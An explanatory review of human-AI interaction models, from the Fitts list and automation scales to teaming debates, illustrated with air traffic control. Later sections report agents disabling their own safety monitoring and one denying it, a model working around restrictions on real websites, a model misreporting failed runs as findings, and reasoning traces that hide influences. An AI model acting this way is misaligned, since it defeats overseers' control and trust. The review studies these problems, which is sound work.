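# Human-machine interaction models for AI that reasons and decides

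## Interaction models and what they assume about the partner

A human-machine interaction model describes who does what between a person and a machine, what information each gives the other, and who has the final say. Psychologists and engineers have developed such models since the middle of the twentieth century, at first for radar rooms, cockpits and remotely controlled vehicles. Most recently, they have developed them for decision-support AI, which analyses a situation and recommends, ranks or drafts decisions that a person may then accept, change or reject. Most models for advanced AI are based on how people work with each other and treat the machine as something like a colleague. They therefore include assumptions about the partner that people working together rarely have to state.

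An air traffic controller might see two aircraft at the same altitude on converging tracks that, in eight minutes, will bring them closer together than the rules allow. The controller could turn one of them or change its altitude or speed. An AI system proposes a right turn for the northern aircraft. An interaction model specifies in advance whether the system shows the turn to the controller or transmits it to the pilot, whether it offers one solution or several, and whether it explains why it chose the northern aircraft. It also specifies whether the aircraft turns if the controller does nothing, and who is responsible if it then comes too close to a third aircraft. Three families of model handle these questions differently.

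### Dividing the work by ability

The oldest family of interaction models assigns each task to whichever partner does it better. In one chapter of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a research plan for American air traffic control, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the day. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and powerfully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

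Engineers know the result as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that, read literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. For the converging aircraft, the computer would work out where the tracks cross and the controller would choose the turn. The 1951 report's example of judgement was a controller in an emergency unlike any he had met, drawing on similar cases he had seen or heard about.

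They were more careful than many of their later readers, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. They also thought people were poor monitors who tend to get bored and inattentive during long idle stretches, so they proposed that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. They argued that a person cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without already understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. They used a different principle to divide decisions between pilot and controller: the best-informed person should decide. The pilot knows about ice on the wings and the fuel remaining, and the controller knows about the other traffic. Even a machine that excels at computing turns may be less informed than its human partner.

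Two complaints about Fitts's list bear on AI. First, Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls it well out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people on many of the items that Fitts credited to people. Second, critics whom de Winter and Dodou review reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argue that automating a task changes what the person does and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Some of these critics wanted designers to ask how automated systems could become good "team players" instead of asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, namely that machines take over what they do better. That may well be right about the history of automation, but it gives little help with a machine whose abilities have to be discovered after it is built.

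### Setting a level of automation

The next family of models sets how much authority each partner has, without considering ability. It began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the review's ten-step scale. Applied to the two aircraft, the scale runs as follows.

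| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The controller finds and issues a solution without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the available solutions |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer proposes one turn |
| 5 | The computer sends the turn to the pilot if the controller approves |
| 6 | The computer sends the turn after a short wait, unless the controller vetoes it |
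| 7 | The computer sends the turn and always informs the controller afterwards |
| 8 | The computer sends the turn and informs the controller only on request |
| 9 | The computer sends the turn and itself determines whether to inform the controller |
| 10 | The computer handles the conflict alone and ignores the controller |

A single level of automation describes a job poorly, because one job contains several functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore asked which functions to automate as well as how far. Their model treats gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting as separate stages, each with its own level of automation. Air traffic control was already automated to different levels at different stages. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998),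 machines did most of the sensing, computing and displaying of aircraft positions, while resolving conflicts was still largely the controller's work.

The choice of which stage of a task to automate matters in practice. In the 1999 experiment *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, they performed best when it carried out the actions, but this arrangement made recovery harder after a failure. When person and machine generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. This was one small simulator study, but it is evidence against the assumption that two sources of ideas are always better than one.

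*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by browsing, running code or operating other software. The levels are named for the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very able agent may still have to consult its user before each action. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort agents by risk and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

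Gao and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers any single scale misleading because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two separately. Either way, a level specifies who may send the turn but doesn't help the controller judge whether the turn is sound.

### Treating the machine as a team member

The third family takes its concepts from research on human teams. A human-AI team consists of people and AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal. The AI is counted as a member, though whether it should be is disputed. Researchers have observed military teams since the 1950s, along with nuclear submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) builds on that work. Members of a team must depend on one another. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a helmet and a map,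 but neither is a teammate. People who each report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, trace a commonly cited definition of human-AI teaming to the psychology of human teams. The fuller definition they quote from a recent literature review requires trust, roles that adapt during the work, and shared intents, situational awareness and mental models. Interaction models draw on four concepts from this tradition.

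A mental model is a person's understanding of how something behaves and what it will do next. A shared mental model is the overlap between team members' mental models. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a shared mental model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. For example, two air traffic controllers can coordinate with little talking if they both know that the aircraft coming in to land has priority and which of them will call the next sector.

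Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will follow. The 1951 warning about taking over in an emergency concerned situation awareness, though the term was not yet common. Team members need a shared understanding of whatever their tasks have in common, but not of everything each of them knows. An AI with perfect radar data may still lack the pilot's remark about icing if the pilot made it by voice and nothing passed it on.

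Common ground is what both parties know and know that the other knows. It lets a controller say "same again for the next one" and be understood. With a machine, the phrase works only if the system can access the earlier case and the controller has good reason to believe that it can.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a partner without checking everything. Chen and colleagues separate trust in automation, which concerns reliability under uncertainty, from mutual trust, which improves communication, consistency and adaptability within the team. For safety, the amount of trust matters less than whether it matches the system's reliability. A controller should rely on the system where it is reliable and check it where it is not, and therefore needs some way to tell the difference.

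Gao and colleagues favour collaboration with AI but warn against treating it as a simple imitation of human teams. That analogy rests on an unstated assumption, which helps explain their warning.

### What a colleague lets us assume

Suppose that the proposed turn comes from an experienced controller at the next desk. The person receiving it can take at least five things for granted:

1. Skill on hard tasks implies skill on easy ones. Someone who can sequence a dozen arrivals around a thunderstorm can also read a call sign.
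2. Stated reasons are a guide to actual ones. If she says she chose the northern aircraft because the other is about to descend, the descent probably did weigh with her. Should it turn out that no descent is planned, her turn needs another look.
3. She reads instructions with common sense. "Keep those two apart" does not invite her to send one of them back to its departure airport.
4. Her priorities are stable and recognisable. If she puts separation before delay today, she will do so tomorrow, and those who work beside her come to know it.
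5. She can bear responsibility. She holds a licence, investigators can question her after an incident, and she can lose her job.

People sometimes violate each of these assumptions. They misremember why they acted, and tired experts make beginners' mistakes. But the assumptions are reliable enough that institutions depend on them. A licensing examiner tests a candidate on a sample of situations and infers competence in the rest, and an investigator asks someone why they acted and treats the answer as evidence.

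The assumption about responsibility differs from the others because most writers on teaming drop it at the outset when the partner is an AI. The National Academies committee reports general agreement that the human should be in charge of the team, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do. The AI may then influence or even make a decision for which only a person can be held accountable. The committee believes a human-AI team will outperform its members only if the people in it can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and control it in time. Three of those four conditions depend heavily on the other assumptions in the list.

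### When the machine reasons and decides

Interaction models for older automation needed few assumptions about the partner. Tech Briefs describes a conflict-resolution algorithm that handles conflicts predicted between two and twenty minutes ahead and accepts a new flight path only if it resolves the original conflict without creating another. A controller can learn those limits, as with a tool. The FAA's design standard *Automation* (2003) requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. For a machine that follows fixed procedures, this covers much of what the user needs to know. Fitts and colleagues had noted in 1951 that a machine would attempt only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for.

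Gao and colleagues distinguish systems that carry out predetermined or rule-based actions from systems that reason and make decisions, to which newer designs add memory, learning and the ability to generalise. Such a system can analyse a situation its designers did not foresee and produce a solution they did not specify. The Fitts list applies less well to these systems because it assigns improvisation and judgement to humans.

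The controller may also have no short list of rules to learn, so she has to predict the system from its past behavior, its explanations and the instructions it has received, roughly as she would predict a colleague. The system's priorities become harder to see. Several turns may all be safe but differ in delay, fuel and extra work for the next sector. An engineer can look up how a fixed algorithm weighs these factors, but in a system that has learned from examples, the weighting may not be written down anywhere, and the user has to infer it from the system's choices. The most readily available habits for doing so are those used to judge people, whether or not the machine meets the conditions under which they work.

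### Handing over a decision and accepting one

The importance of those conditions depends on when the person gets involved. In delegation, the person hands a decision to the AI before seeing what it will decide, while in adoption, they accept its output after seeing it. For example, a controller delegates by telling the system to resolve all conflicts above a certain altitude for the next hour, and adopts by looking at a right turn the system proposes and approving it.

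On the ten-step scale, levels 2 to 5 allow adoption, and from level 7 upwards the person has delegated. Level 6, which gives the person a short time to veto, can be either. A controller who reads the turn and lets it run has adopted it, but one who is busy with another conflict during that time has delegated without meaning to. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the approver adopts the risky actions that the agent brings forward and delegates the rest, including recognising which actions are risky.

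A controller needs different evidence to adopt a proposed turn than to delegate. She can check a turn against her own view of the traffic if she has enough time and skill, and a stated reason helps only if it reflects what produced the turn. To delegate, she has to predict how the system will handle cases that have not yet arisen, so it matters greatly whether its success on the hard cases she has seen carries over to easy ones she has not. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, held that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A controller who approves each turn can rely on the first four, but once she has delegated and moved on to other traffic, she relies mostly on prediction. It would therefore be consistent for her to accept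 nearly every turn the system proposes and still decline to let it run the sector.

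## Teammate or tool: the dispute and the studies behind it

The dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate is about as old as interactive computing. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces it to J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. In 1960 Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills supplemented their own. In 1962 Engelbart treated the computer as one of several aids, along with language, methods and training, that extend what a person can do. Tong presents these as opposing paths, but even Licklider left it to people to set the goals and evaluate the results. The main disputants today also want people in charge, but they disagree about whether the word "teammate" helps designers achieve that.

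### The case for a teammate

The National Academies committee argues that an AI system that works interdependently with people can be a teammate without resembling a person. It considers humanlike features misleading and suggests that human-animal teams may be a better comparison than human teams. A search dog and its handler, for example, depend on each other even though the dog cannot discuss the plan. The committee believes that treating the AI as a teammate lets designers draw on more than thirty years of research into how teams coordinate.

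The committee describes an experiment with a remotely piloted aircraft in which software filled one of the three crew positions. The software could exchange messages with its human teammates in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also adopted the software's way of working, and coordination broke down across the crew. A designer who thought of the software as a tool might have checked only that each message was correct.

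Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that newer systems strengthen the case for treating AI as a teammate. AI agents can plan work in several steps, review and revise their own output, and act without waiting for an instruction. Teams need clear roles, but also members who can change roles when circumstances change. An air traffic system with these abilities might normally propose turns, take over routine messages to pilots when a storm builds up, and hand them back afterwards. Lou and colleagues think people underuse such systems because they still regard them as static tools. Their paper is a review with a research agenda, so this is more a forecast than a finding. They also concede that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision and may mislead users by telling them what they expect to hear.

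### Shneiderman's case for powerful tools

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman debated the future of computing with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that know their users' interests and act on them without being asked. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control, and he still argues for it in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

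His main argument is that people who depend on automation have to be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the outcome. This is harder when the machine acts on its own initiative. He would therefore keep the available actions visible on the screen and let the user choose among them. He would also fit many AI systems with the equivalent of a flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

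He also objects to the social expectations that come with the word. Computers have no emotions, though some developers believe autonomous machines will seem less threatening if they act like friends. *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, an SF Magazine article on Shneiderman's work, reports a similar warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. Robert finds that people who treat humanlike robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, or form wrong beliefs about what they are for. A controller who thinks of the system as a conscientious colleague may assume it would warn about a third aircraft, even though nobody designed it to look for one.

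Shneiderman prefers what he calls supertools. His example is the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but leaves the choice of picture to the photographer. He thinks automation need not reduce human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he recommends high levels of both, accepts that some situations need full control by the person or by the computer, and warns against excessive control by either.

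### Replies, and the question of blame

The National Academies committee answers that calling an AI a teammate does not imply that it is human or that people lose control of it. A team can have a commander, and some members may have no authority over anyone. The committee is right about the definition, but a definition in a report has little influence on what users take the word to mean. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni likewise objects to "partner", which he calls a mistaken humanising of AI.

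McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to fellow human factors researchers online and got other replies. Christopher Miller argued that researchers should at least permit the idea of machine teammates because users already regularly treat machines as teammates. Michael Rayo thought "tool" was a dangerous word too, because designers who think of software as something like a hammer may overlook how software that interprets data affects its users' thinking, for instance by framing a problem in a particular way.

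Shneiderman's camera example is a good answer to the claim that a powerful system must also be a partner, but a weaker one to the argument that a system should take initiative. A photographer sees the picture at once and can take another, but a controller who has delegated an hour's traffic cannot inspect each turn before it happens.

Recent studies of responsibility support part of Shneiderman's argument and complicate the rest. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments comparing a person who works with an AI to a person who works with another person. In one of them, 602 participants judged mishaps in processing bank loans. When the harm was serious, they rated the person about 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, if that person had worked with an AI instead of another human, so the AI's involvement did not blur responsibility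 for these participants.

That person may have had little say in the decision. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some worked with AI that made consequential decisions, which they had to explain to the people affected. These workers were accountable for the outcomes even though the AI now had authority over the decisions. Together with the experiments, this suggests a sharper version of Shneiderman's worry, in which the blame is clear but falls on someone without control.

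Workers may be unsure who would answer for an error even before one occurs. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports that designers and developers hesitated when a language model was meant to contribute to reasoning or decisions as a teammate would. They found it harder to justify decisions and to tell who was responsible for an error, and some delayed or avoided using technically capable systems. They were happy to have a model as a teammate for brainstorming, where the output was provisional and a person clearly had the final judgement.

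### What researchers have called a human-AI team

Both sides argue as if "human-AI team" meant one kind of arrangement. Hughes and Habli checked this assumption by examining published experiments that used the term.

They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 and found 552. Removing duplicates, books and similar items left 366. Of these, 288 had the phrase "human-AI team" or a variant in the title or keywords, and 261 of those were about the subject. They excluded nine more that were inaccessible or used the phrase only as a keyword, which left 252. Of these, 111 used "human-AI teaming" only for the performance of some system that included people and AI, and gave no further information about the set-up. Excluding these, and then papers about building AI systems, left 119, of which 57 described experiments. Four of those experiments involved no AI. The final sample was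 53 papers containing 54 studies, because one paper contained two.

Hughes then coded each study with a taxonomy that psychologists had made for human teams. One part classifies what each member does, such as advising others, managing others or solving problems that have a correct answer. The other part describes the team as a whole through six characteristics:

- how the members' work is interdependent
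- whether their roles are interchangeable
- who leads
- how information flows
- where the members are
- how long the team lasts

Hughes and Habli grouped studies that matched on the first four. Five groups had at least three studies each.

| Type of team | Studies | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person and one AI take turns in different roles, with one in charge | An AI suggests what a photograph shows and the person gives the final answer |
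| Ad-hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more members in different roles work closely together and share leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer carry out aerial reconnaissance |
| Ad-hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth in different roles because they need each other, with one in charge | A person directs an AI cook in the video game *Overcooked* |
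| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI share the same role and the leadership | Both drive cars and score goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the same role and the leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

Each of the other 12 studies was either unique or similar to only one other. A controller who approves a turn that the system has proposed would be an example of the first type.

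Most of the teams were small, and most of the AI members were advisers. Four papers tested two team make-ups each, bringing the total to 58 make-ups, of which 34 paired one person with one AI. The AI advised others in 32 studies and managed others in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. In 18 studies (a separate count from the 18 in the table), the person's job included accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation and making the final decision. Deciding whether to accept a recommendation is adoption, so much of the research on AI teammates offers little evidence about delegation.

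### Where the human categories break down

Two of the six characteristics did not apply well to AI. Physical distribution normally means whether team members can easily talk face to face or have to communicate through computers. An AI is usually inside a computer, so Hughes and Habli instead recorded whether the person and the AI were in the same room or environment, real or simulated. Life span means how long a team exists as a working unit. They could not determine this for many experiments, so they recorded whether, in real life, the task would be a single event or part of a longer arrangement. They did not trust either substitute enough to group studies by it.

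The difficulty with coding life span matters more for the dispute. Teams normally last beyond one interaction, and Hughes and Habli say this is one way teaming differs from using a tool. But participants in an experiment may work with the AI for an hour and never again. Some teams are therefore coded as long-lived because of the job they imitate, even though their members had no shared past in which to learn each other's habits.

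The usual definition of human-AI teaming also fits the studies badly. It requires each member to have unique and complementary capabilities, but in seven studies the person and the AI had the same role. It also requires the AI to act as a team member, but in the 18 AI Assistant studies the person kept control throughout and could have done the whole task alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such an AI is more than a tool, and add that, with some generosity, one could find team characteristics in a calculator. Applying the definition strictly would remove both groups, which total 25 studies, or 46% of the sample.

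A finding about "human-AI teams" may therefore hold for only one type. For example, an experiment on shared leadership in *Rocket League* gives little guidance for a task in which one person always decides. Studies with the same team size or field of application may still examine different types, since three of the five types pair one person with one AI and most types occur in several fields.

Games and classification tasks dominate the sample. Sixteen studies used teamwork games and 12 had participants classify objects, while only seven concerned aviation, the military or space. Losing a game has few consequences for a participant, and no investigation follows. The search may account for some of the imbalance because it missed studies that use other terms. The sample also leaves out the remotely piloted aircraft experiment, which its authors described as "human-autonomy teaming". Hughes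 screened and coded the papers alone, so another reader might have classified some differently.

### Agents presented as teammates at work

Software companies now sell agents as teammates that join a group's chats and documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) notes that use of the term has grown faster than the evidence for it, and *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that calling an agent a teammate doesn't show that it performs well. The latter cites research in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

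The most detailed workplace evidence comes from *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. Each team could give the agent the same access as a human colleague. It answered requests and, on its own initiative, filed bug reports, proposed meetings and sent private messages. Its developers had specified its friendly tone. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Some of the researchers had built the agent, but they took no part in the interviews or the analysis.

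The agent's initiative produced some of the best results and some of the worst. It found a bug by a route that one user thought no human would have tried. It also treated every file in a shared folder as current, so one morning developers found many comments about "errors" that were only differences between versions. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs and posted a link to a poster that its maker was not ready to show. When it reacted to a request for help in the team chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent.

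Users disagreed about what the agent was, as the researchers do. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another team gave it a name and female pronouns. After an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him, as a team member, to raise such things offline. A colleague who saw the message concluded that the agent had feelings. Shneiderman and Robert warn about this kind of misplaced expectation, though other users said the friendly manner helped them trust the agent. Several wanted it to earn its independence as a new employee would, by doing easy tasks well first.

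Qadri and colleagues reject both labels. A person starts a tool and sets its limits, whereas this agent started work itself and influenced what other people did. But calling it a "teammate" suggests that it has something at stake, such as a reputation, which it does not. They propose treating agents as a new kind of non-human actor in an organisation, with explicit rules about who is responsible for what they do. Their evidence comes from one company and one agent, which its developers had designed to be sociable and proactive, so the interviews cannot show how much each trait contributed to the problems. A less chatty agent might have prevented the arguments about its personality, but it would still have needed to recognise outdated documents.

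## How AI reasoning differs from a human colleague's

Qadri and colleagues propose treating agents as a new kind of actor, but this leaves open how that actor reasons and where it is likely to fail. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, written partly for the Dutch defence ministry, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) argue that people who work with AI need a mental model of how it differs from them. They believe such a model is hard to form because people habitually measure all intelligence against their own.

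### Human intelligence as one form among many

Following the physicist Max Tegmark, Korteling and colleagues define intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals". This definition doesn't mention people, so an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial could be intelligent in its own way, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

Korteling and colleagues trace the limits of human thinking to biology. Nervous systems evolved over more than a billion years to perceive, move and stay alive, while deliberate reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old and relies on the same tissue. Working memory handles perhaps 10 to 50 bits a second. Some mechanisms that help perception also distort reasoning. For example, active nerve cells suppress their neighbours, which sharpens what we see by exaggerating differences. Korteling and colleagues think the same exaggeration skews how people weigh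 evidence. Psychologists have described more than 200 biases, and training does little to remove them.

Computers and brains have different constraints. One AI system can copy a learned skill directly to another, and connected systems can exchange data without putting it into words. Signals in a computer travel at almost the speed of light, compared with at most 120 metres per second in a nerve. However, the brain uses far less energy than a computer.

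People find it hard to multiply two six-digit numbers and easy to recognise a friend in a photograph, but computers could multiply long before they could recognise anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this reversal, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. If someone concludes that a machine is generally clever because it did something difficult, they are judging the task by how hard it would be for a human. Korteling and colleagues therefore want professionals to study how AI perceives, generalises and makes mistakes before working with it.

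Korteling and colleagues argued in 2021 from existing literature and reported no new experiment. Their argument is weakest where it moves from hardware to behaviour. Different origins and materials make a different pattern of abilities likely, but we can't infer from them what that pattern is, and much of the pattern the paper described no longer holds.

### What has overtaken the 2021 account

Korteling and colleagues expected that AI would have trouble interpreting human language and symbols for some time to come. They thought people would remain better at handling unexpected situations and finding creative solutions to ill-defined problems, so they recommended building many narrow systems instead of pursuing a general one. But they noted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could learn new language tasks from a few examples, and they saw no reason why images and sound should be different.

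General-purpose models have since moved well past these limits. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. A system with these scores is hard to describe as a specialist that fails outside fixed procedures.

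The 2021 account also credited AI systems with strengths that current models lack. It described them as more consistent than people, logically correct and free of any hidden agenda, and said that two AI systems working together would hardly ever misunderstand each other because they would be parts of one system. This is a fair description of the conflict-resolution algorithms that air traffic control already had. It fits language models badly because they learn from human writing, usually exchange information in words and can give different answers to the same question.

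The claim that even a general AI would have a profile of abilities unlike a person's has lasted much better. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports it, although most of the differences are not the ones Korteling and colleagues had in mind.

### Jagged performance

An AI system's performance is jagged when it succeeds at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. The most striking successes are in mathematics. In late 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written version is 1,147 pages long. Physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

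In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test of six models on work that its staff do. Epoch graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of an employee, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

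Epoch's staff do skilled work, so failing to match them does not mean failing at something easy. An earlier round of the test, in October, gives a clearer example. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this round covered 11 tasks and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest average, also 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, when running a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The same model scored 98% on research-level mathematics. A mathematician of that standard would very probably have asked why a fifth of the results were blank.

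Summary scores can hide this unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index and 164 on the software part, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. From those scores, a reader would expect the model to be almost as good at software as at mathematics. The 65% can mislead too because, according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on all of those tasks if a person had submitted it. They also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually managed it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

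AI models seem to be weak at coming up with new ideas in research, though not in mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In a study described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents spent twelve weeks writing papers and reviewing each other's. They were good at finding mistakes but produced few new insights.

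Hong and colleagues noticed that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. This may explain part of the contrast with mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail, but no similar check exists for choosing a research question. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Owen and Bye's task also had a measurable target.

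The pattern also changes quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, its successor had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A controller who spent the spring learning where a system makes mistakes could be wrong about it by the autumn. She also can't assume that a system that has just sequenced a dozen arrivals around a storm will read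 a call sign correctly, though users readily make that kind of inference.

### Wording and unintended permission

A controller who asks a colleague the same thing in two ways will usually get the same answer, but a language model's answer depends more on the wording. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, recall that early users of ChatGPT seemed to get better answers by offering it a cash tip, stressing that the answer was important, or threatening it with punishment.

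*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether offering a model a tip or threatening it improves its answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither made much difference to the overall score. On individual questions, however, a change of wording could make a correct answer considerably more or less likely, and it was hard to predict which. This variation does not show in the average, but it affects a user who sends one request about one pair of aircraft, and no rule for phrasing the request reliably improves the answer. Newer models may be steadier than those tested.

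The wording of instructions also has to convey what the system may do. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Nobody had intended this. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be a "benign" excess of persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not consider these its most severe incidents. They are relevant to interaction because the agents were carrying out routine coding tasks, as Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

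In the same month, Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

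Suppose a controller tells an agent to clear a backlog of flight-plan changes before the end of the shift, and an alert keeps interrupting the work. A human colleague would know that the deadline is no reason to turn the alert off. The controller wouldn't think to mention the alert, because the instruction is about flight plans. Both companies' accounts suggest that an agent can understand the task and still misjudge how much the instruction allows. They don't show how often this happens. The companies were reporting on their own systems, and the frequency can't be estimated from a handful of incidents without knowing how many tasks went as intended.

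### Errors that copies share

Korteling and colleagues treat copying as an advantage because a skill learned by one AI system becomes available to every similar system. A misunderstanding spreads the same way. If a human air traffic controller misreads an unusual clearance, the controller in the next sector may well read it correctly, but an AI model used in both sectors may misread it in both.

A second opinion is a weaker safeguard when it comes from another copy of the same AI model. Two people who agree provide more evidence than one because they have different histories and tend to make different mistakes. A second copy of a model can catch a slip because its output varies randomly between runs, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from the training both copies share.

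Switching to another company's model may not prevent the same errors. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* compares how agents apply business policies. When two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells services to AI developers, and the exact figures may not carry over to other fields because applying business policies is a narrow kind of work. The overlap in errors is still plausible, because laboratories train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and copies of a single model have even more in common.

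About two-thirds of the 936 research agents in Maier's account ran on Claude models, so many of the reviewers closely resembled the writers. They were still reliable reviewers when they ran the code behind a result. Running code produces evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the text, whereas a second model reading the same page may repeat the first one's mistake. The equivalent check for a proposed turn would be to calculate the new flight paths with separate software.

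### Reasoning traces and the computation behind the answer

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is itself output, although it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. The computation that produces each word happens inside the network, where the user can't see it.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces disclose what influenced a model's answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek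 R1 in 39%.

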